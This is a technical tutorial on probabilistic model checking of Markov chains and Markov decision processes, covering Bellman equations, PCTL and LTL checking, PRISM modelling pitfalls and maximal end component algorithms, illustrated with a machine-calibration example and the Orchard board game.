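# Probabilistic model checking of Markov chains and Markov decision processes

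## Markov chains, decision processes and the questions asked of them

Probabilistic model checking is an automatic method for calculating how likely a system is to meet a requirement when its behaviour is partly random, for example because a network loses messages, a component wears out, or a distributed algorithm deliberately tosses coins. The user supplies a mathematical model of the system, with its possible states and the probabilities of moving between them, and a requirement, such as "the probability of ever reaching a failure state is at most 0.001". A program then analyses the model and reports whether the requirement holds or, if the user asks, the probability itself. Where the model leaves some decisions open, the program can also return a policy (a rule for making those decisions) that achieves the best or worst probability.

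Probabilistic model checking covers every possible run of the model, however rare. Simulation estimates from a sample of runs, which works badly when the event of interest happens once in ten million runs.

Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, analyse a children's board game, First Orchard. The players must pick all the fruit from four trees before a raven arrives. A die decides most moves, and the players choose only when it shows a basket, which lets them take any fruit. The full game has around 22,500 states, from which a model checker can compute the highest achievable probability of winning, the expected number of rounds, and which fruit to take when the die shows a basket. Engineers ask the same questions about airbag systems and pacemakers. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, survey such uses, including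 a fault-tolerant circuit design where the method exposed a flaw in an earlier analysis.

Baier, Hermanns and Katoen, in *The 10,000 Facets of MDP Model Checking*, trace Markov decision processes to a problem Richard Bellman posed in 1957, about when to inspect or repair a machine that sometimes produces defective items. Algorithms for verifying probabilistic programs followed in the 1980s, mainly to show that randomised algorithms were correct, and in the early 1990s Courcoubetis and Yannakakis published the work that Baier and colleagues regard as seminal. Over the same years, researchers extended temporal logics, formal languages for stating requirements, to probabilities, and in the late 1990s to continuous time.

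Three tools recur in the literature. PRISM is the long-established general-purpose checker, and other tools can also read its modelling language. Storm is an open-source checker, about ten years old, known for its speed and its Python interface. mcsta is part of the Modest toolset, which is built around the Modest modelling language. Developers compare such tools on the *Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set*, a public collection of probabilistic models with queries and recorded tool results.

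### Chains and paths

A discrete-time Markov chain consists of a set of states, one of them initial, and a probability $P(s,s')$ of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ in one step. The probabilities out of each state sum to 1. They depend only on the current state, so any part of the past that affects the future must be included in the state. Labels such as "fail" mark the states used in requirements. A state where the run is over has a single transition, back to itself.

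A path is an infinite sequence of states in which every step has positive probability. The probability that a run begins with a particular finite sequence $s_0 s_1 \dots s_n$ is the product

$$P(s_0,s_1)\cdot P(s_1,s_2)\cdots P(s_{n-1},s_n).$$

A standard construction from measure theory extends these products to sets of infinite paths, including all the sets that the usual requirements describe. It assigns probabilities to sets because a single infinite path often has probability zero. The most important set contains every path that enters a given group of target states $T$, and its probability is called the reachability probability of $T$. This equals the sum of the probabilities of all finite sequences that end on their first arrival in $T$.

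### Decisions and policies

A Markov decision process (MDP) adds choice to a Markov chain. Each state offers one or more actions, and each action has its own probability distribution over next states. At each step, an action is selected, and the next state is then drawn at random from that action's distribution. A Markov chain is the special case with one action in every state.

The source of the choices in a Markov decision process depends on the application. In *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues list the unknown behaviour of an environment, the order in which concurrent components run, and details the modeller left out. A controller that an engineer is designing can also make the choices.

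The following small MDP is the running example. It can represent a machine with a job to do, which can calibrate itself first (action $a$) or attempt the job immediately (action $b$).

| State | Action | Next state and probability |
|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | $a$ | $s_1$ with 0.7, $s_0$ with 0.3 |
| $s_0$ | $b$ | goal with 0.5, fail with 0.5 |
| $s_1$ | the only one | goal with 0.6, $s_0$ with 0.2, fail with 0.2 |

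The states goal and fail loop to themselves forever.

The paths of an MDP have probabilities only once a policy (also called a strategy, scheduler or adversary) fixes the choices. In general, a policy looks at the whole history so far and picks an action, perhaps at random. Fixing a policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain. Under the policy that always plays $a$, the run $s_0\, s_1\, \text{goal}$ has probability $0.7 \cdot 0.6 = 0.42$, and the run that needs two attempts at calibration, $s_0\, s_0\, s_1\, \text{goal}$, has probability $0.3 \cdot 0.7 \cdot 0.6 = 0.126$. Infinitely many other runs also reach goal. From $s_0$, calibration eventually succeeds with probability 1, and each visit to $s_1$ leads to goal with probability 0.6 or back to $s_0$ with probability 0.2, so the total probability of reaching goal is $0.6 + 0.2\cdot 0.6 + 0.2^2 \cdot 0.6 + \dots = 0.6/0.8 = 0.75$.

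For an MDP, a reachability probability means the maximum or the minimum over all policies. There are infinitely many policies, since they may use history and randomness in any way. The computation is still feasible because memoryless deterministic policies, which assign one fixed action to each state, are enough to attain both the maximum and the minimum.

The reason is roughly this. Until a run has reached the target, its chance of doing so depends only on the current state and on what the policy does from there on. Two histories that end in the same state face the same possible futures, so a continuation that is best after one is best after the other, and remembering which of them occurred gains nothing. Tossing a coin between two actions yields a weighted average of their values, which cannot beat the better of the two. In the example, playing $a$ once and $b$ ever after reaches goal with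 probability 0.64, and a fair coin at every visit to $s_0$ gives about 0.59. Both lie between the 0.5 of always playing $b$ and the 0.75 of always playing $a$. (A full proof needs more care, because a policy can keep choosing actions that look optimal and yet put off its arrival forever.)

This no longer holds when the requirement contains a deadline. Suppose the machine must reach goal within two steps. Always playing $a$ succeeds with probability 0.42, and always playing $b$ succeeds with probability 0.5. The best policy plays $a$ first, then plays $b$ if calibration failed and one step remains, which succeeds with probability $0.42 + 0.3 \cdot 0.5 = 0.57$. This policy has to count steps. Baier and colleagues make the same point about limits on accumulated cost, where the policy must keep track of the cost so far.

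### The Bellman equations

Even memoryless deterministic policies are too many to try one by one, since thirty states with two actions each allow more than a billion. The algorithms instead compute the value of each state, meaning the optimal probability from that state, from equations that tie it to the values of its successors. These are the Bellman equations. For the maximum probability of reaching $T$ they read

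$$x_s = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \in T,\\ 0 & \text{if no policy can reach } T \text{ from } s,\\ \max_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, x_{s'} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. For the minimum, min replaces max, and the value is 0 wherever some policy can avoid $T$ for certain. The equations for the maximum can have more than one solution, in which case the true values are the smallest.

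With goal as the target, the example gives two equations:

$$x_0 = \max(0.7\,x_1 + 0.3\,x_0,\; 0.5), \qquad x_1 = 0.6 + 0.2\,x_0.$$

If $a$ is the better action in $s_0$, then $x_0 = 0.7\,x_1 + 0.3\,x_0$, which simplifies to $x_0 = x_1$. The second equation becomes $x_1 = 0.6 + 0.2\,x_1$, so both values are 0.75. This exceeds the 0.5 that $b$ gives, so $a$ is the better action.

If $b$ is better instead, then $x_0 = 0.5$ and $x_1 = 0.7$. Action $a$ would then be worth $0.7 \cdot 0.7 + 0.3 \cdot 0.5 = 0.64$, which is more than 0.5, so $b$ is the minimising choice rather than the maximising one. The values 0.5 and 0.7 therefore solve the equations for the minimum.

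Under every policy, a run ends in goal or fail with probability 1, so the probabilities of fail follow from those of goal. From $s_0$, the maximum probability of fail is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ and the minimum is $1 - 0.75 = 0.25$.

| Policy | Goal from $s_0$ | Fail from $s_0$ | Goal from $s_1$ | Expected steps from $s_0$ to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always $a$ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 3.04 |
| always $b$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |

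The last column is an expected reward. The modeller attaches a non-negative number to states or actions, representing time, energy, money or lost messages, and asks for the average total until the run reaches a target. In the Bellman equations, each state now adds its own reward to the weighted average of its successors' values. With a reward of one per step, always playing $a$ gives $e_0 = 1 + 0.7\,e_1 + 0.3\,e_0$ and $e_1 = 1 + 0.2\,e_0$, so $e_0 = 85/28$, or about 3.04.

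*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) follows the usual convention that a path which never reaches the target has infinite reward. By this convention, the expected number of steps to goal is infinite for every policy in the example, because each policy fails with probability at least 0.25. The figures in the table are finite only because their target includes both goal and fail.

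### Which policy a safety claim is about

Suppose the requirement is that the machine fails with probability at most 0.3. Always calibrating meets this requirement, but never calibrating does not. If an unknown environment or an unspecified scheduler makes the choice, the requirement has to hold for every possible choice. It does not, because the maximum probability of failure is 0.5. In *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking*, Kwiatkowska and Parker define a probability bound on an MDP as holding only if it holds under all policies. Checking an upper limit on the probability of something bad therefore requires the maximum probability, and checking a lower limit on the probability of something good requires the minimum.

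An engineer who controls the choice can instead use the same model to check whether some policy keeps the probability of failure below 0.3. One does, and the checker returns that policy, "always $a$", with its failure probability of 0.25. Quoting that figure for a machine whose operators are free to skip calibration would be a serious mistake.

Both readings assume that the policy can observe the current state. This assumption is harmless for a worst-case claim, since an environment that observes less can do no more damage than one that observes everything. But a controller may be unable to carry out the best policy for the MDP if its sensors cannot tell $s_0$ from some other state. Models with partial observation cover this case, but they are far harder to analyse. Baier and colleagues list several basic questions about them that no algorithm can decide in general, including whether some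 policy makes the expected cost of reaching a goal exceed a given threshold.

### Doing without a discount factor

Reinforcement learning also uses MDPs and Bellman equations, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now counts only $\gamma^t$ times its size. This makes the mathematics much easier. Write $B(x)$ for the result of a Bellman update, which puts the current estimates $x$ into the right-hand side of the equations. With discounting, any two vectors of estimates satisfy

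$$\max_s |B(x)_s - B(y)_s| \;\le\; \gamma \, \max_s |x_s - y_s|.$$

The update is a contraction, a property that *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats as central to the theory. The equations therefore have exactly one solution, and repeated updates approach it from any starting point. If the last update changed no estimate by more than $\delta$, the remaining error is at most $\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which gives a simple test for when to stop.

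At $\gamma = 1$ the inequality guarantees only that errors do not grow, and the stopping test divides by zero. In the example, if two estimates for $(s_0, s_1)$ are $(1, 1)$ and $(0.8, 0.8)$, one update leaves the values for $s_0$ at 1 and 0.8, as far apart as before.

But any two updates together shrink the gap in this model to at most 0.44 of its size. More generally, Baldan, Gurke and colleagues (2025) show in *Approximating Fixpoints of Approximated Functions* that if every policy leaves each state some chance of reaching a final state, then some fixed number of updates, taken together, is a contraction. This property fails when a policy can circle forever inside a group of non-final states, and the solution may then not be unique.

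Discounting, even with $\gamma$ close to 1, gives a value that is no longer the probability specified in the requirement. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the value of goal from $s_0$ drops from 0.75 to about 0.55. The worst-case value of fail drops from 0.5 to 0.45, which understates the risk in a safety claim, and a failure a hundred steps away would hardly count. At $\gamma = 0.7$, $b$ looks better than $a$ for reaching goal, only because it is quicker.

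One drawback of undiscounted questions is that they can take longer to answer. Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues (2026) note in *The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms* that the popular iterative methods generally need exponential time in the worst case, whereas repeated Bellman updates take only polynomial time for any fixed discount factor. To see how slow convergence can be, suppose a process tosses a fair coin, starts again at every tail and finishes only after twenty heads in a row. It finishes with probability 1, but the chance that it does so in the first twenty steps is less than one in a million. If the updates start from zero, the estimate for the initial state is therefore still below 0.000001 after twenty rounds, and each further round raises it by less than that.

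## From a model and a property to a reachability problem

The running example is small enough to list every transition in a table, but a model with thousands or millions of states is too large to write out by hand. Instead, the user writes a short description, and the tool expands it into states and transitions. The tool then turns the requirement into a question about reaching certain states. If the description or the requirement contains a mistake, the tool still computes a precise answer, but to a different question from the one the user intended.

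### Writing the model

A model in the PRISM language consists of modules. Each module has variables, normally with a finite range, and commands that change them. A state of the model is one combination of values for all the variables. A command has a guard, which is a condition on the variables, and a list of updates with their probabilities. The command is available in every state that satisfies the guard. The running example needs only one module:

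```
mdp
module machine
  s : [0..3] init 0;    // 2 is goal, 3 is fail
  [a] s=0  -> 0.7:(s'=1) + 0.3:(s'=0);
  [b] s=0  -> 0.5:(s'=2) + 0.5:(s'=3);
  []  s=1  -> 0.6:(s'=2) + 0.2:(s'=0) + 0.2:(s'=3);
  []  s>=2 -> true;     // stay there
endmodule
label "ready" = s=1;
label "goal"  = s=2;
label "fail"  = s=3;
```

Two guards hold when `s=0`, so the policy has a choice there.

When a model has several modules, each can read any variable but change only its own. If commands from different modules are available in the same state of an MDP, the policy chooses which module moves. Commands in different modules that share an action name must execute together, and their probabilities multiply.

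Volk and colleagues use this mechanism in their model of the Orchard board game. One module covers the die and the player, another the trees, and a third the raven. The action `pickAPPLE` appears in both the player module and the tree module, so the turn ends and an apple disappears in a single step.

They also build the game in Python with the Stormvogel library. The user writes one ordinary function that lists the actions available in a state, and another that takes a state and an action and returns the possible next states with their probabilities. The state records the fruit left on each tree, the raven's distance and the current result of the die. It omits the number of players, because they all play as a team, and the contents of the basket, because the fruit left on the trees already determines who wins.

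To build the model, the tool starts from the initial state, tries every available action, and adds each successor not already in the model. It repeats this for each new state until no more appear. In Stormvogel, the user defines when two states count as equal. If that definition omits a relevant variable, the search merges states whose future behavior differs.

The small variant of Orchard has two trees with two fruits each and a raven two steps away. During play, the trees have 8 possible configurations and the raven has 2 possible positions, giving 16 combinations. Each occurs once before the throw and once for each of the four results of the die, giving 80 states. Another 8 states are losses and 2 are wins, for a total of 90. The same count for the full game gives 22,469, which matches the number Storm reports. Counting states by hand is a quick way to check a new model.

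The query `Pmax=? [ F "PlayersWon" ]` returns the highest probability of eventually reaching a state labelled `PlayersWon`, which is about 0.571 for the small variant and 0.631 for the full game. The returned policy is also fairly easy to interpret. For example, suppose one apple and two cherries remain in the small variant, the raven is two steps away, and the die shows the basket. Taking a cherry leaves a winning probability of 19/24 (0.79), compared with 20/27 (0.74) for taking the apple, because an empty apple tree would waste every later throw of an apple.

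### PCTL and checking from the inside out

PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic) has formulas $\phi$ about states and formulas $\psi$ about paths:

$$\phi ::= \text{true} \mid a \mid \neg\phi \mid \phi\wedge\phi \mid P_{\bowtie p}[\psi], \qquad \psi ::= X\,\phi \mid \phi\;U\,\phi \mid \phi\;U^{\le k}\,\phi$$

Here $a$ is a label, $\bowtie$ is one of $<,\le,\ge,>$, and $p$ is a probability. A path satisfies $X\,\phi$ ("next") if its second state satisfies $\phi$. It satisfies $\phi_1\,U\,\phi_2$ ("until") if it reaches a state satisfying $\phi_2$ and every state before that satisfies $\phi_1$. The version with $k$ also requires the path to reach the $\phi_2$ state within $k$ steps. Two common abbreviations are $F\,\phi$ ("eventually"), which stands for $\text{true}\;U\,\phi$, and $G\,\phi$ ("always"), which means that the path never reaches a state violating $\phi$.

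A state satisfies $P_{\ge p}[\psi]$ if the paths from it that satisfy $\psi$ have total probability at least $p$. In an MDP, this must hold under every policy. Similar formulas with $R$ in place of $P$ bound an expected reward.

An "until" formula $\phi_1\,U\,\phi_2$ becomes the problem of reaching a $\phi_2$ state once the tool treats every state that satisfies neither $\phi_1$ nor $\phi_2$ as a dead end. The probability of $G\,\phi$ is 1 minus the probability of reaching a state that violates $\phi$. In a Markov decision process, the maximum probability of $G\,\phi$ is therefore 1 minus the minimum probability of reaching such a state, and vice versa.

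Formulas can contain other formulas, and the tool works from the innermost outwards. In $P_{\ge 0.4}[X\,P_{\ge 0.6}[F\,\text{goal}]]$, the inner formula has a lower bound, so the tool computes the minimum probabilities of reaching goal. In the running example, these are 0.5 from $s_0$, 0.7 from $s_1$, 1 from goal and 0 from fail. The inner formula therefore holds in $s_1$ and goal, and the tool marks those two states as if the user had given them a label. For the outer formula, action $a$ moves from $s_0$ to a marked state with probability 0.7, and $b$ with probability 0.5. The minimum is 0.5, which is above the bound of 0.4, so $s_0$ satisfies the whole formula.

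Nesting can magnify numerical errors. If the inner bound were exactly 0.7, a solver that returned 0.6999999 for $s_1$ would leave $s_1$ unmarked. Action $a$ would then never lead directly to a marked state, and the outer minimum at $s_0$ would drop from 0.5 to 0.

For a Markov chain, "next" takes a single multiplication of the transition matrix by a vector of zeros and ones, as Kwiatkowska and Parker show. A formula with a step bound $k$ takes $k$ such multiplications, with the entries for target states reset to 1 each time. In an MDP, each round also takes the maximum or minimum over the actions. The maximum probabilities of reaching goal in the running example develop as follows:

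| Steps allowed | From $s_0$ | From $s_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.661 | 0.714 |
| no limit | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A step bound in the formula fixes the number of iterations, so the tool needs no convergence test and the only error comes from rounding. Without a step bound, the tool has to solve the Bellman equations. In both cases, the total work for PCTL grows linearly with the length of the formula and polynomially with the number of states.

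### LTL and the automaton product

PCTL puts a probability bound around each temporal operator separately, which makes it awkward for describing a sequence of events along a single path, such as "the machine calibrates successfully and later fails". LTL (linear temporal logic) allows temporal operators inside one another, so this event becomes $F(\text{ready} \wedge F\,\text{fail})$, where ready is the label of $s_1$. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) lists typical patterns for robots and other autonomous systems, including $GF\,a$ ("$a$ holds infinitely often"), $FG\,a$ ("from some point on, $a$ always holds") and $G(a \rightarrow F\,b)$ ("$b$ follows every $a$").

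The tool first translates the formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton, a finite machine that reads the labels along a path and updates its state at each step. Its acceptance condition is a list of pairs $(A, B)$, where $A$ and $B$ are sets of automaton states. The automaton accepts a path if, for at least one pair, it visits $A$ only finitely often and $B$ infinitely often.

The automaton for the example has three states. It starts in $q_0$, moves to $q_1$ on reading ready, moves from $q_1$ to $q_2$ on reading fail, and then stays in $q_2$. Its only pair has $A = \emptyset$ and $B = \{q_2\}$.

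Next, the tool builds the product, whose states pair a model state with an automaton state. The model moves as before, and the automaton updates its state by reading the label of each new model state. Because the automaton is deterministic, it adds no choices and leaves every probability unchanged. Seven of the twelve possible pairs are reachable here. Four of these only loop to themselves, and the other three behave as follows.

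| Product state | Action | Next state and probability |
|---|---|---|
| $(s_0,q_0)$ | $a$ | $(s_1,q_1)$ with 0.7, $(s_0,q_0)$ with 0.3 |
| $(s_0,q_0)$ | $b$ | $(\text{goal},q_0)$ with 0.5, $(\text{fail},q_0)$ with 0.5 |
| $(s_1,q_1)$ | the only one | $(\text{goal},q_1)$ with 0.6, $(s_0,q_1)$ with 0.2, $(\text{fail},q_2)$ with 0.2 |
| $(s_0,q_1)$ | $a$ | $(s_1,q_1)$ with 0.7, $(s_0,q_1)$ with 0.3 |
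| $(s_0,q_1)$ | $b$ | $(\text{goal},q_1)$ with 0.5, $(\text{fail},q_2)$ with 0.5 |

The tool then looks for end components of the product. An end component is a set of states and actions within which some policy can keep the process forever, visiting every state of the set. Baier and colleagues credit Luca de Alfaro with the crucial observation that, under any policy, the states and actions that a run repeats infinitely often form an end component with probability 1. An end component is accepting if, for some pair, it contains a state from $B$ and none from $A$. The four looping states are the only end components in this product, and only $(\text{fail},q_2)$ is accepting. (The next section gives the general search.)

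We now compute the maximum probability of reaching $(\text{fail},q_2)$. From $(s_0,q_1)$, the best action is $b$, which gives probability 0.5. The maximum probability from $(s_1,q_1)$ is therefore $0.2 + 0.2\cdot 0.5 = 0.3$. At the start, choosing $b$ gives probability 0 because it skips calibration, while repeating $a$ leads to $(s_1,q_1)$ with probability 1, so the maximum from the start is also 0.3.

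The policy that achieves this value plays $a$ until calibration has succeeded once, then plays $b$. No memoryless policy for the original machine does as well, since always playing $a$ gives 0.25 and always playing $b$ gives 0. The automaton state provides the memory that the policy needs. To find a minimum probability, the tool computes the maximum for the negated formula and subtracts it from 1.

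End components matter more when a system is supposed to run forever. Suppose goal led back to $s_0$, so that the machine started another job, and the requirement were $GF\,\text{goal}$. Every way of doing jobs risks failure, so the only end component is fail, which is not accepting. The probability of completing infinitely many jobs is therefore 0 under every policy, and the tool can show this without solving any equations.

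In the worst case, LTL checking takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Baier and colleagues attribute one exponential to translating the formula into an automaton and the other to making that automaton deterministic. No algorithm can avoid this for MDPs in general, although Kwiatkowska and Parker note that a single exponential suffices for Markov chains. The time is only polynomial in the size of the model. Requirements are usually short, and the automaton in the example needed three states. But the product can have as many states as the number in the model times the number in the automaton, so even a modest automaton can make a large model too large to check.

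### Finding probabilities of exactly 0 or 1

Before solving any equations, the tool searches the model's graph for states whose probability is exactly 0 or 1. The searches depend only on which transitions are possible, so rounding cannot affect them. An MDP needs four searches because the maximum and minimum probabilities can differ. In the table below, an action "may enter" a set if it has a positive probability of moving into it. In the last column, $s_0$ has an extra action that waits there, and both goal and fail are targets.

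| States sought | Search | Target: goal | Target: goal or fail, with waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| maximum 0 | Start with the target. Keep adding states where some action may enter the set. The answer is all the other states. | fail | none |
| minimum 0 | Start with the target. Keep adding states where every action may enter the set. The answer is all the other states. | fail | $s_0$ |
| maximum 1 | Delete states that cannot reach the target, then actions that may enter a deleted state. Repeat until nothing changes. The answer is what remains. | goal | all four |
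| minimum 1 | Start with the minimum-0 states. Keep adding non-target states where some action may enter the set. The answer is all the other states. | goal | goal, fail |

In the original example, the search for states whose maximum probability of reaching goal is 1 first deletes fail, which cannot reach goal. It then deletes action $b$ and the only action of $s_1$, because both may enter fail. Now $s_1$ has no actions left and cannot reach goal, so the search deletes it, along with action $a$, which may enter $s_1$. This leaves $s_0$ without actions, so it is deleted too, and only goal remains. The values of goal and fail are therefore known, and the tool has to compute those of $s_0$ and $s_1$ from the two equations of the previous section.

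Checking a requirement such as "the run ends with probability 1" needs only the searches. In the twenty-heads process, they show that every state can still reach the end, so the probability is 1.

Computing expected rewards requires the same searches, to separate finite values from infinite ones. Kwiatkowska and colleagues look for the states that reach the target with probability 1, under all policies for a maximum expected reward and under at least one policy for a minimum.

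### Common modelling errors

A deadlock is a reachable state in which no command is available. By default, PRISM adds a loop to such a state and prints a warning. This is harmless if the run was meant to end there. But if the modeller forgets the command for `s=1`, the machine stays in $s_1$ forever after a successful calibration, and the minimum probability of failure falls from 0.25 to 0, so the broken model looks safe. Besides the warning, one symptom is that the probabilities of goal and fail no longer add up to 1 under the policy "always $a$". The query `E [ F "deadlock" ]` produces a path to the faulty state, and the option `-nofixdl` turns the warning into an error.

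An unbounded variable, often a counter, can make the state space infinite. The search then keeps finding new states until it runs out of memory or hits a limit, such as Stormvogel's `max_size`. Adding a round counter to the Orchard state would make the state space infinite, because a game can last arbitrarily long if the die keeps showing fruit from an empty tree. Volk and colleagues instead count rounds with a reward, which adds no states, and find that a full game takes between 20.9 and 22.3 rounds on average, depending on the policy. If a requirement does depend on a counter, the modeller can often cap the counter at the largest value that matters.

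PRISM gives no warning when a query asks for a maximum but the requirement needs a minimum. If the machine must reach goal with probability at least 0.7 whatever its operators do, `Pmax=? [ F "goal" ]` returns 0.75, which makes the requirement appear to hold. The bounded form `P>=0.7 [ F "goal" ]` is safer because PRISM then uses the minimum, 0.5, and reports that the requirement fails. It is useful to run both `Pmin` and `Pmax`, since the gap between them shows how much the probability depends on the policy. Queries with several objectives need extra care because, inside `multi(...)`, PRISM by default checks whether some policy meets all the bounds, not whether every policy does.

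The modeller may also give the policy a choice by accident, and the waiting action is a typical example. It leaves the maximum probability of reaching goal at 0.75 but lowers the minimum from 0.5 to 0, because a policy can now wait forever. This kind of mistake usually produces a minimum of 0 for an event that plainly ought to happen. If waiting belongs in the model but waiting forever is unrealistic, the user can restrict the analysis to fair policies, which must eventually take any action that is available again and again. Requiring fairness for $a$ and $b$ restores the minimum to 0.5.

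Overlapping guards create choices too, and their effect depends on the first line of the file. With `dtmc` in place of `mdp`, PRISM prints a warning and picks between $a$ and $b$ with equal probability, so the example returns the fair-coin value of 0.59. If the line is missing, PRISM assumes an MDP, and the policy resolves choices that the modeller meant to be random.

A spelling mismatch in the published Orchard model creates an unintended choice. The player module has an action `nochoice`, which the tree module spells `noChoice`. Names are case-sensitive, so the two commands do not synchronise, and the tree module's command is available on its own in the five states where the players have won. Storm reports 29,354 pairs of a state and an available action, five more than the rules of the game produce. The extra actions only loop, so every answer is still correct. The same mistake in `pickAPPLE`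 would let the tree module remove apples at any time, and the best policy would remove them all before the first throw.

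## Finding and collapsing end components

Suppose again that the machine in the running example can wait in $s_0$, using a third action that returns to $s_0$ with probability 1. The equations for the maximum probability of reaching goal become

$$x_0 = \max(0.7\,x_1 + 0.3\,x_0,\; 0.5,\; x_0), \qquad x_1 = 0.6 + 0.2\,x_0.$$

The first equation now holds whenever $x_0$ is at least as large as the other two terms. It is at least $0.7\,x_1 + 0.3\,x_0$ exactly when $x_0 \ge x_1$, which means $x_0 \ge 0.6 + 0.2\,x_0$ and simplifies to $x_0 \ge 0.75$. Every $x_0$ from 0.75 to 1 is therefore a solution. The true value is the smallest, 0.75, because waiting does not help the machine reach goal.

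Updates that start from zero still increase towards 0.75, but they don't show how close the current estimate is. The usual remedy, covered in the next section, is to compute a second sequence of estimates that starts at 1 and decreases. The upper estimates for $s_0$ would be 1, 1, 0.86, 0.818 and so on towards 0.75 without the waiting action, but they never drop below 1 when it is included. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) notes that the upper bound often remains at this trivial value.

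The minimum probability of reaching goal is now 0, for the reason given in the previous section. But every $x_0$ from 0 to 0.5 satisfies the equations for the minimum, so estimates from above never fall below 0.5. Here the graph search for states with minimum 0 solves the problem, because it finds $s_0$ before iteration begins.

The tool has to look for a more general structure than actions that return to their own state with probability 1. Deleting those actions would fix this example, but the same problem arises when a policy can switch between two states indefinitely, even if neither state has such an action.

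### Definition

An end component consists of a non-empty set of states $T$ and, for each state $s$ in $T$, a non-empty set $A(s)$ of actions available there. It must meet two conditions:

- **Closed:** if $a \in A(s)$ and $P(s,a,s') > 0$, then $s' \in T$.
- **Connected:** using only the chosen actions, every state in $T$ can reach every other state in $T$ with positive probability.

A maximal end component (MEC) is an end component that is not contained in a larger one. In the machine with waiting, $s_0$ and the action wait form a MEC, and so do goal and fail, each with its own loop. The states $s_0$ and $s_1$ do not form a MEC together, because the only action of $s_1$ can lead to goal or fail.

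If two end components share a state, their union is also an end component, since a policy can move between them through the shared state. Each state therefore belongs to at most one maximal end component (MEC), as *An O(n^2) Time Algorithm for Alternating Büchi Games* (2011) notes.

Inside an end component, a policy can reach any of its states with probability 1. The policy has a positive chance of getting there within a fixed number of steps, and if it fails, it is still inside the component and can try again. All states of a maximal end component (MEC) therefore have the same maximum probability of reaching a target.

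This also explains why the equations have too many solutions. If a MEC contains no target state, we can give all its states the same number $c$, at least as large as the value of every action that leads out. Each state has an action that stays inside, and the weighted average of the values of that action's successors is $c$. The maximum is therefore $c$, so the equations for these states hold however large $c$ is.

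### The classical algorithm

A strongly connected component of a graph is a largest possible set of states in which every state can reach every other. An end component always lies within one of these, so an action that may leave its strongly connected component cannot belong to any end component. The classical algorithm uses this fact repeatedly:

1. Find the strongly connected components, counting every transition with positive probability.
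2. Delete every action that may leave the component of its state. If a state has no actions left, delete it and every action that may enter it, and continue until no such state remains.
3. If step 2 deleted anything, return to step 1. Otherwise, the remaining components are the MECs.

The following model has six states.

| State | Action | Next state and probability |
|---|---|---|
| $t_1$ | move | $t_2$ with 1 |
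| $t_2$ | back | $t_1$ with 1 |
| $t_2$ | up | $t_3$ with 1 |
| $t_3$ | move | $t_4$ with 1 |
| $t_4$ | back | $t_3$ with 1 |
| $t_4$ | try | goal with 0.5, fail with 0.2, $t_1$ with 0.3 |
| goal, fail | loop | itself with 1 |

In the first round, $t_1$ to $t_4$ form one component, because "try" can lead from $t_4$ back to $t_1$. But "try" can also lead to goal or fail, so the algorithm deletes it. In the second round, no action leads from $t_3$ or $t_4$ back to $t_1$ or $t_2$, so the component splits into $\{t_1,t_2\}$ and $\{t_3,t_4\}$. The algorithm then deletes "up", which leads from the first to the second. It deletes nothing in the third round, so the MECs are $\{t_1,t_2\}$, $\{t_3,t_4\}$, $\{\text{goal}\}$ and $\{\text{fail}\}$.

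In the machine with waiting, the algorithm's first round finds the component $\{s_0,s_1\}$ and deletes $b$ and the only action of $s_1$. Since $s_1$ now has no actions, the algorithm removes it, along with action $a$, which may enter $s_1$. Only $s_0$ and the waiting action remain.

### Replacing each MEC by one state

For a maximum reachability probability, the tool merges each MEC into a single state, which keeps the actions of all its members except those that surely stay inside. If a MEC has no way out and contains no target, it becomes a dead end with value 0. The result is called the MEC quotient. For the machine, this removes the waiting action and restores the original model. For the six-state example, it gives:

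| Merged state | Action | Next state and probability |
|---|---|---|
| $\{t_1,t_2\}$ | up | $\{t_3,t_4\}$ with 1 |
| $\{t_3,t_4\}$ | try | goal with 0.5, fail with 0.2, $\{t_1,t_2\}$ with 0.3 |

Both merged states have the same value $x$, which satisfies $x = 0.5 + 0.3\,x$, so $x = 5/7 \approx 0.714$. The solution is unique because, under every policy, a run of the quotient ends in a target or a dead end with probability 1, so estimates from above and below both converge to this value.

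In *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) give a machine-checked proof that merging preserves the maximum. Merging cannot lower the maximum because it only shortens paths. It cannot raise the maximum either, because a policy in the original model can match an optimal policy of the quotient. When the optimal policy picks an action in a merged state, that action belongs to some state in the MEC. The policy in the original model can first move to that state, which it reaches with probability 1, and then take the same action.

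The second half also shows how to turn the policy for the quotient into one for the original model. In the example, the policy goes from $t_1$ to $t_2$ before it takes "up", and from $t_3$ to $t_4$ before it takes "try". Picking an arbitrary action that attains the maximum in the original equations is not safe. In the machine, waiting and calibrating are both worth 0.75, but a policy that always waits never reaches goal.

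Shorter paths do matter if the requirement has a deadline. Reaching goal from $t_1$ takes at least four steps in the original model, but in the quotient it can take only two, with probability 0.5. A tool must therefore answer step-bounded queries on the original model.

MOVES RWTH's *End component elimination*, a page of the Stormvogel documentation, demonstrates the procedure on a small MDP. It uses Storm to find a two-state MEC, highlights it in a picture of the model and then eliminates it. Some tools merge end components as they explore the model instead of building the whole quotient in advance. A later section describes this method.

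### Minimum probabilities and rewards

A policy can avoid the target forever by staying in any MEC that does not contain it. All states in such MECs therefore have a minimum reachability probability of 0, and the tool merges them into a single dead end. In the machine with waiting, $s_0$ becomes part of this dead end, and the minimum probability from $s_1$ falls from 0.7 to 0.6.

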